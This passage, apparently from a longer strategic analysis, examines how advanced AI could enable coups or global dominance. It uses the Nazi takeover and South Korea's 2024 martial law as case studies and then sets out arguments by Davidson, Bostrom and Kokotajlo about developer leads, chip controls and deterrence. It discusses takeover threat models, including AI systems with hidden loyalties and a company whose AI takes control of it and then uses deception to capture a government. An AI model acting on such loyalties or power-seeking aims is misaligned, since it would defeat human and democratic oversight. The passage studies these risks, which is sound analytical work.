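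Coups are also rare in the states that would matter most for world dominance. Singh says that the most vulnerable governments are neither well-established democracies nor well-established dictatorships, and that poverty and earlier coups add to the risk. Pakistan's army took over a nuclear-armed state in 1999, but Pakistan was not a great power. In 1991, plotters tried to seize control of the Soviet Union, which was a great power, but they failed.

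### Germany, January 1933 to August 1934

Hitler's takeover of Germany combined legal steps with illegal violence and took about eighteen months. He had tried a coup in Munich in 1923, but the police stopped it with gunfire. The second time, he gained office first and then won or forced the cooperation of one institution after another.

| Date | Event | Whose cooperation it required |
|---|---|---|
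| 30 January 1933 | Hitler became chancellor | President Paul von Hindenburg appointed him on the advice of conservative politicians |
| 28 February 1933 | A decree suspended civil liberties after a fire at the parliament building | Hindenburg signed it, and the police enforced it |
| 23 March 1933 | The Enabling Act let the cabinet make laws without parliament | The Catholic Centre Party voted for it; the Social Democrats voted against |
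| 14 July 1933 | The Nazis became the only legal party | Most other parties had already dissolved themselves under pressure |
| 30 June–2 July 1934 | The SS killed the leaders of the SA, the Nazis' own mass militia, and other opponents | The army supplied weapons and transport |
| 2 August 1934 | Hindenburg died, and Hitler took over his powers | Soldiers swore an oath to Hitler personally |

The conservatives expected to control Hitler, since the Nazis held only three cabinet posts. But one of the three, Hermann Göring, also ran the interior ministry of Prussia, where about three-fifths of Germans lived. This gave him command of the Prussian police, and he soon added tens of thousands of Nazi militiamen to the force.

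The Enabling Act needed a two-thirds majority and passed by 444 votes to 94. Of the 647 deputies, 109 were absent, nearly all of them Communists and Social Democrats whom the government had arrested or driven into hiding. The act would still have received 69 per cent of the vote if all the absentees had attended and voted against it, or if they had stayed away and the Centre Party's 73 deputies had voted against it. It would have failed only if both groups had voted against it. The vote was not free, because armed SA men filled the building, but the Social Democrats who attended still voted no.

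The army was the only institution that could have removed Hitler by force. It had only about 100,000 men, while the SA claimed some three million by 1934 and wanted to replace it. When Hitler had the SA's leaders murdered, he removed the generals' main rival. Most generals also wanted the larger army he had promised.

Germans had refused to cooperate with an earlier takeover. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Trade unions called a general strike, many senior civil servants refused to take Kapp's orders, and the central bank would not give him money. He gave up after four days. In 1933 about six million people were unemployed, which made a strike much harder, and civil servants were taking orders from a chancellor the president had lawfully appointed.

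### South Korea, December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea attempted a self-coup that lasted about six hours. At around 10.30 pm on 3 December 2024 he declared martial law on television, accusing the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of activities against the state. A military decree then banned all political activity, including the assembly's.

South Korea's constitution requires the president to end martial law if a majority of the National Assembly demands it. President Yoon Suk Yeol therefore needed soldiers and police to prevent 151 of the assembly's 300 members from gathering to vote. His defence minister and several commanders sent troops, and police blocked the gates. But the blockade was incomplete, and some members climbed over the fence. Staff piled furniture against the doors, and crowds gathered outside.

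At about 1 am, 190 assembly members, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted unanimously to end martial law. The troops began to leave, and Yoon agreed to lift it at about 4.30 am. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag members out of the chamber, and that he had not carried out the order. The deputy head of the intelligence service testified that he had refused to help arrest politicians. The assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025.

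Yoon came closer to succeeding than the unanimous vote suggests. If the soldiers and police had kept out another 40 members, the assembly could not have reached a majority. Many soldiers moved slowly or avoided using force, and after the vote, every officer had a clear public reason to expect that others would stop obeying Yoon. Yoon needed everyone to obey on the same night, whereas Hitler asked for one concession at a time and gave most of the groups involved a reason to agree.

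### Gradual removal of checks

A gradual takeover avoids the problem Yoon faced, because officials never have to choose a side on a single night. The people defending checks on power then have the coordination problem. A judge who objects to one new law, for example, may get little support from colleagues who are waiting for something worse.

V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, asks thousands of experts to rate political systems. In its 2025 report, it found that 45 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2024 and 19 more democratic. Of the 45, 27 were democracies when the decline began, and 18 of those had since stopped being democracies. V-Dem classified 91 countries as autocracies and 88 as democracies, and estimated that 72 per cent of the world's people lived under autocracy.

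V-Dem counts a country as declining only once its decline is large enough to measure, and stops counting it once it has recovered, so the figure of 18 out of 27 does not mean that two-thirds of democracies with an ambitious leader will collapse. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a full decline from democracy to dictatorship as rare. The figure and the guide can both be right, because most democracies never start a serious decline, but many of those that start one fail to stop it.

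### The argument that AI could replace the people a coup needs

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power even in an established democracy. The argument has five main premises:

1. Anyone who seizes a state now needs many people to cooperate, and their ability to refuse is an important safeguard.
2. AI systems will eventually be able to do most of the work of soldiers and officials.
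3. Governments will give such systems important military and administrative jobs.
4. A few people may end up controlling these systems, because the systems openly obey one leader, are secretly loyal to someone, or are much better than any that other people can use.
5. Laws and courts cannot stop such a group if the systems that enforce their decisions obey the group.

The group seizing the state might be a head of state and a few allies, or the leaders of an AI company. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that the need for human cooperation limits how extreme a project can be, whether it is a coup, an invasion or running Amazon. She expects AI to remove that limit.

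The South Korean case supports the first premise well. A force of machines that obeyed only Yoon would not have moved slowly or ignored an order to clear the chamber. But many coups need only a few active participants. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes seized a country by persuading other forces not to intervene.

AI might therefore make a coup easier long before it replaced every soldier. In the payoff table, commander B joins a coup once more than 60 per cent sure that the other side will. If everyone knew that half the country's forces were machines that would obey the president, many human officers would expect the president to win and would not resist. If everyone knew instead that the machines would refuse illegal orders, officers would expect a coup to fail. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accordingly recommend building AI systems that follow the law and refuse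 to help with coups.

### Rival AI, powerful opponents and physical force

One objection to the fourth premise is that rival institutions would have AI too. Courts, legislatures, opposition parties and competing companies could use it to detect a plot and organise against it. Davidson and his co-authors reply that one developer might get far ahead once AI does most AI research, and might not share its best systems. Institutions might also buy their AI from the same supplier, so a hidden loyalty in that supplier's systems could affect all of them.

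The reply is convincing for a company with a large lead, but much less so while several developers are roughly level and can inspect each other's systems. However, even a legislature with excellent AI does not command the army, so equal access to AI would help it foresee a self-coup by the head of state more than it would help it stop one.

Most people with power would also lose from such a takeover, including generals, judges, legislators, business owners and rival politicians. They have good reason to block it while they still can. 80,000 Hours accepts that they would fight hard to keep their power, but thinks they might not understand in time what was happening, because technology was changing too fast or because the group was deliberately misleading them.

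Germany's conservatives were powerful and well informed, but they misjudged Hitler and helped him into office. South Korea's legislators understood the danger within minutes because Yoon had announced martial law on television. This objection therefore works best against a sudden, open seizure and is weaker against a slow one, especially if each powerful person hopes to end up on the winning side.

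The objection to the second and third premises is that physically controlling a country still takes people. Software cannot occupy a parliament building or guard a prison, and data centres depend on technicians and electricity that opponents could cut off. The reply is that armed forces are likely to adopt more autonomous weapons, particularly if they fear falling behind a rival country, and that a coup may need only a small force.

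For now the objection is strong. A small force has been enough to seize a state in the past because much larger human forces chose not to fight it, and a few machines would not give them a new reason to hold back. Replacing most of an army with machines would take years and be hard to hide, so legislatures would have time to set rules about whom the machines obey. AI could take over office work sooner than soldiering, so it may first help leaders already in power who want to monitor opponents or replace officials who refuse orders.

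Even a successful group would control only one state. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that no single institution today makes all the important decisions, so a group that seized a government could still be far from dominating the world. If the state already led in AI, the group could try to use that lead to outgrow other countries, as Davidson suggests.

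## Whether a lead in AI could become dominance

A group that seized one powerful state would still face every other state, and an AI company that pulled ahead would still face other companies and governments. The argument that a lead in AI could nevertheless bring world dominance has five steps:

1. One developer or state gets ahead of the others.
2. As progress speeds up, the gap widens, or a gap of the same number of months becomes worth more.
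3. The leader turns its better AI into military, economic or political power.
4. Rivals fail to copy the leader, combine against it or attack it in time.
5. The leader chooses to use its advantage.

If each step were 70 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance of all five happening would be about 17 per cent. Much depends on the size of the lead, because an actor that was very far ahead could gain power more easily and would leave its rivals less time to respond.

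### Bostrom's front-runner

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that the front-runner's chances of dominance depend mainly on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Projects in a technology race are often some months apart. If the change takes days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the second one starts. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and none is likely to get far enough ahead to dominate.

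For cases in between, Bostrom gives the example of a project with a six-month lead. The project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to a system that does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach a very advanced superintelligence. By then, its rival is still three months away from the first of those milestones. Bostrom thinks the leader could use its advantage to shut down competing projects and take permanent control.

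In the example, the rival stays six months behind. A real rival might close some of the gap by copying the leader's methods, renting its AI or just learning which approach had worked.

### Kokotajlo's argument from gradual progress

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that a single project might get far ahead even if AI did not improve suddenly. Many people who doubted a sudden improvement had concluded that no project would. He assumed, following Christiano, that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but go 10 to 100 times faster.

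Kokotajlo's argument, which he restated in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, starts from the claim that a 30-year technological lead would have been enough to conquer the world during or after the Industrial Revolution. Germany in 1939, for example, might have been able to defeat the entire world of 1910. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, the lead a conqueror needs should shrink in proportion, to between three years and about four months. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology. An AI company that kept one for a few years might therefore gain a decisive strategic advantage. Kokotajlo originally put the chance that some AI project could do this at 30 per cent or more.

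If AI capability doubles every 12 months, a six-month lead makes the leader's AI about 1.4 times (2^(6/12)) as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader's AI 64 times (2⁶) as capable.

Kokotajlo later found a mistake in this argument, which he thinks its critics had missed. He had assumed that a lead measured in months would stay the same length while progress sped up. He compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If a strong wind pushes both cars equally and provides 90 per cent of the first car's acceleration, the distance grows only slightly and the lead in seconds shrinks a great deal. The wind represents everything that both AI projects can learn from published research and other companies.

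The table shows the two extremes for a leader that starts six months ahead.

| Time for capability to double | Leader's advantage if it stays six months ahead | Leader's lead if its advantage stays at 1.4 times |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 6 months |
| 6 months | 2 times | 3 months |
| 3 months | 4 times | 6 weeks |
| 1 month | 64 times | 2 weeks |

The middle column fits projects that discover everything for themselves, and the right-hand column fits projects that improve almost entirely through shared ideas. Kokotajlo now thinks that if a project contributes only a small part of the general progress, keeping a three-year lead would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead in the twentieth century. But he thinks a company that did about 30 per cent of the important research could probably still gain a decisive strategic advantage.

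### How far apart AI developers are

No American company has kept a clear lead recently. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between November 2025 and March 2026, the highest score passed from Google to OpenAI, back to Google, and then to OpenAI again. By May 2026 OpenAI's best model scored 159, Google's 157, Anthropic's 156 and Meta's 155. The margins of error are larger than these differences. The top score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a three-point gap represents less than three months of progress.

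The United States is more clearly ahead of China. According to Epoch AI, since 2023 every top-scoring model has been American, and Chinese models have been seven months behind on average. The gap has ranged from four to fourteen months.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat leading American models on many of the tests Moonshot published. A blogger's analysis, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), estimated the gap between Chinese and American models in several ways.

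| Measure | Gap (months) |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, looking back | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Epoch index, looking back | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Trend lines on the Epoch index, looking back | 6.1 |
| Chinese trend on the Epoch index, looking forward | 11 |

Agent tasks and short programming problems make up more than half of the Artificial Analysis index by weight, and Kimi K3 does well on both. On the Epoch index, Kimi K3's preliminary score falls between those of two OpenAI models released in February and March 2026.

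The American lead over China can be measured backward, as the time since American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now, or forward, as the time China will need to match the best American model. The forward estimate uses Anthropic's Mythos Preview as its reference, which was well ahead of earlier models when Anthropic announced it in April. The forward gap matters more for dominance because it is the time the leader has to act before its rival catches up, but it is much less certain because it depends on projecting Chinese progress. The central estimate of the forward gap for Moonshot alone is about nine months.

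Other comparisons suggest the gap is very small. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7 per cent apart, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 per cent in October. These percentages depend on the scale of the test and do not show how many months a follower needs to catch up.

Comparisons of public models can also understate the lead, because companies use new models before releasing them. As scaling01 notes, Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview, or an earlier version of it, six weeks before the company announced it. The summer estimates may also be out of date, because OpenAI has released its GPT-6 models since July.

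Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. The gap in their scores suggests a longer lag. It averages 8 points, about the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released more than eight months apart. The two figures can differ because the top score rises in jumps. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 152 when it came out in April, five months after Google had passed that score. But three days later, OpenAI released a model that scored 159.

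If open-weight models stay this close, nobody can keep a monopoly on a given level of capability for long. A leader would have to gain dominance within months or make the gap much larger.

### Whether each month of lead is worth more

AI progress has sped up on some measures. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. It forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

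These figures allow a rough test of the premise that faster progress makes the same lead worth more. If time horizons double every seven months, as METR earlier estimated, a model five months ahead would have a time horizon 1.6 times as long as its rival's. If they double every 3.6 months, it would be 2.6 times as long. The increase is real, but the advantage is still far below the factor of 64 that comes from monthly doubling and a six-month lead.

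The increase also depends on the measure. Epoch AI reports that the top score on the Epoch index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, so five months of progress is worth about six points at any point in that period. In a separate study, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, which makes it easier to train AI on them. Progress may not have sped up as much in diplomacy or military planning.

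The gap could grow much faster if AI took over AI research. 80,000 Hours suggests that the first company to automate its research might gain a lasting advantage if its rivals were far enough behind or its initial jump was large enough. But progress might soon slow down, or rivals might automate their own research within a few months. If AI improved mainly by using more computing time on each answer, rather than through expensive training, more companies could afford to compete.

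Automation would also reduce how much progress the companies share, since fewer human researchers would publish papers or change jobs. The leader's advantage, measured in months, would then shrink less as progress sped up. This is probably the best remaining reason to take Kokotajlo's original argument seriously.

### Chip controls and pacing

Governments can widen the gap by restricting the chips their rivals use, as American controls on AI chips are meant to do. As scaling01 points out, chips also determine how many copies of a model a country can run and how fast those copies work. Two countries with equally good models could therefore have very unequal amounts of AI labour. A chip shortage could also lengthen the time between new models.

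If Moonshot's models are five months behind when they come out, the lag grows to 11 months just before the next release with a new model every six months, or to 17 months with a new model every year. This assumes that no other Chinese company does better and that each new model still starts only five months behind. The second assumption may be optimistic if Moonshot has fewer chips to train the new model.

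Proposals to slow AI development could narrow the gap between the leader and its rivals. Employees of leading AI companies have signed an open letter calling for the ability to pace the development of the most advanced AI. OpenAI responded that the world may at some point need to pace AI progress, according to thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

A company that slowed down alone could lose its lead within months, because the other leading American companies are close behind. A law that applied only to American companies could erase much of the United States' lead over China. If it made developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, each wait could use up about half of a five-month lead. The actual loss would be smaller, because people and older AI systems could continue the research.

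Another plan aims to prevent any one actor from getting far ahead. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group that Kokotajlo leads, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, make AI companies more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). As Lawfare describes the plan, the United States and China would reveal much more of their AI research to each other. The group thinks the American government could already make its own companies slow down with very little preparation. Getting China to accept and obey a matching limit would be much harder, since each country would fear that the other was continuing in secret.

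### Turning better AI into power

A country with the best AI might still fail to benefit most from it. The American think tank RAND (2026) describes competition in AI as five related but distinct races. Three are to develop artificial general intelligence, to turn AI into military power, and to adopt AI throughout the economy. Britain's experience with industrial machinery and Ding's work on later technologies both suggest that one country can win the development race and another the adoption race.

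A modest general lead in AI can come with a large lead in a skill that matters for war. The Chinese model Kimi K3 seemed only about five months behind on the Epoch index, but in a joint British and American test of cyberattack ability it scored 32.2 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

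Disarming a nuclear power would take much more than good hacking. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a state with a decisive strategic advantage would need to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept. If a rival could still launch 100 warheads after a first strike, a missile defence with a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one would have only about a 37 per cent chance of stopping them all. Raising that to 90 per cent would require a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each warhead. Superintelligent AI might find another way to disarm a rival, but nobody has shown that one exists.

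Advanced technology also depends on supplies. One critic of Kokotajlo's argument objected that the German army of 1939 would have failed in 1910 because the world did not yet produce enough fuel and steel of the right quality to keep it moving. Kokotajlo replied that the army could have conquered western Europe before its economy collapsed. The objection still matters for AI, because a design for a superior weapon is of little use until someone builds the factories to make it.

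A project's size also affects whether its lead could become dominance. Another critic noted that an AI project spending $1 billion a year, as DeepMind was in 2019, made up only about 1/100,000 of the world economy and would have to double about 17 times to match the rest of the world. Anthropic's revenue in October 2026 was much larger, but it would still have to double more than ten times to do so.

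Christiano agreed that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this could happen over shorter periods as progress sped up. His doubts were about companies. Kokotajlo answered that he imagined a company taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and some deception, rather than by fighting it. He thought this would probably happen after the company's own AI had taken control of the company. This argument depends less on a lead over other countries than on weaknesses in a government's internal checks, as in an AI-enabled coup.

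### Trade, copying and coalitions

Christiano's main objection was that a company sells its technology to fund further development. If it keeps everything to itself, its competitors will earn more, buy more computers and catch up. He also argued that if computing power determines who wins, a project with more of it than everyone else combined would already account for a large part of the world's spending and would look more like a coalition of states than a company.

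Kokotajlo replied that AI companies can survive for years on investors' money, as DeepMind did while losing about a billion dollars a year. But he later accepted that this would be harder if AI made the whole economy grow very fast. Investors who could afford the leading project one year might be too poor, by comparison, to fund it a few years later. A government could pay for a secret project through taxes, though, which is one reason a state has a better chance than a company.

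A company can also sell access to its AI without revealing how it works, much as Google sells advertising on its search engine but keeps its ranking methods secret. The leading American AI companies mostly do this now, but it has not stopped competitors from training their own models on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has repeatedly reported that Chinese companies do this. scaling01 thinks distillation explains some of China's recent progress, but nobody outside those companies knows how much.

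Rivals could also pool their research. Kokotajlo doubted that a large coalition could keep its findings from the leader, because so many members would leak. He expected two or three blocs of similar strength to form. If he is right, coalitions might prevent one actor from dominating, though they would still concentrate power in fewer hands. But Qin's rivals had decades to combine and failed to do so, and AI developers might have only months.

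### Whether rivals would attack the leader

A state that could not catch up might try to sabotage the leader. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence based on this threat, called "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM). If any state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, so ideally no state would try. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*.

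An important weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that AI progress has no obvious point at which a rival should act, whereas a state usually knows when somebody has fired missiles at it. According to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, intelligence about a rival's AI would probably not be reliable enough to justify starting a war. A state might also hurry to build superintelligence before anyone could attack, since it could then block the attack. The threat of attack could therefore speed up a race and make war more likely.

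*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025), rates the chance of a preventive war over AI as low. It rates the chance as relatively higher if a state already has a monopoly on artificial general intelligence and wants to keep it. This fits Powell's model, because a state with a monopoly loses relative power as its rivals catch up. The United States was in that position with nuclear weapons after 1945 but did not attack.

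How threatened a rival feels depends on several judgements. Patell and Guest note that a rival may doubt that AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is about to get one, or that Americans would use it to destroy another country's independence. Suppose a government puts the probabilities of these three things at 30, 50 and 50 per cent, each assuming the ones before it. The chance of all three is then 7.5 per cent. If the United States convinced that government that the last probability was only 20 per cent, the chance would fall to 3 per cent. An attack that carried a 5 per cent risk of nuclear destruction might seem worthwhile in the first case but not in the second.

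The rival may also fear a company as much as a government. A study cited by Patell and Guest found that after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. An American company with no plans to work with the armed forces could therefore still provoke a response against the United States.

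Other researchers want states to prepare for such dangers without trying to win or stop the race. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and developing defences against AI-enabled weapons. A country that can withstand sabotage has less reason to panic about it. Good defences would also make it harder for a rival to turn a temporary lead into dominance.

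If war is unlikely, fewer people will die in one, but fear of attack will also do less to stop the leader in AI. Rivals could still sabotage the leader without going to war, but this would have to cause a delay of more than a few weeks to make much difference. A leader with several data centres and backup copies of its AI could probably recover from a single attack.

### Whether the leader would use its advantage

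Bostrom accepts that a government with a decisive strategic advantage might decline to use it. Its leaders might be satisfied with less than the whole world, doubt that they would win, disagree with one another or object on moral grounds. Some of these reasons restrained the United States during its nuclear monopoly. Bostrom worries that an AI acting on its own goals might have none of these reasons for restraint.

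A leader might also fail to recognise its advantage. One participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's argument expected several AI projects to gain a decisive strategic advantage at different times but not use it, because none would be sure of having it. A nine-month lead leaves little time to test a new capability, agree on a plan and carry it out.

A leader in AI that did not want to dominate would find it hard to prove this to others, for two reasons that Patell and Guest identify. The gains from domination might be larger than any penalty for breaking a promise, so an aggressive government could pretend to be restrained until it was strong enough to dominate. Even a sincere government might change its mind after gaining so much power, or lose office to one with other aims.

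Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could promise not to attempt domination and also try to make it difficult for itself. For example, it could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern its AI systems. They doubt such measures would reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain an overwhelming advantage. But most rivals would be less certain, and the measures would only have to last until the rival caught up.

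### Copying, speed and secrecy

Historical cases are a less reliable guide to AI because it differs from earlier sources of power. A trained AI model is a computer file, so its owner can run as many copies as it has chips for, whereas Britain could not copy its skilled engineers or Albuquerque his soldiers. Being easy to copy also makes theft more dangerous for the leader. Soviet spies obtained the design of the plutonium bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to mine uranium and build reactors. A government that stole an AI model could use it almost immediately if it already had enough chips, so control of chips may protect a lead better than secrecy does.

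Faster progress mostly helps the leader. Britain's rivals had decades to copy its industry, and the Soviet Union took four years to end the American nuclear monopoly. If AI progress became ten times faster, a government might have to understand a new threat, find allies and respond within weeks. Followers with good AI could respond faster too, but elections, treaties and factory construction would speed up much less.

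AI may also make large projects easier to hide. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to 80,000 Hours. A project that used AI to do most of its research might need far fewer people, so fewer could spy or object. Its data centres would still be large and use a lot of electricity, so a rival could probably tell that the project existed. But the rival might badly misjudge its progress, as the CIA did with the first Soviet bomb.
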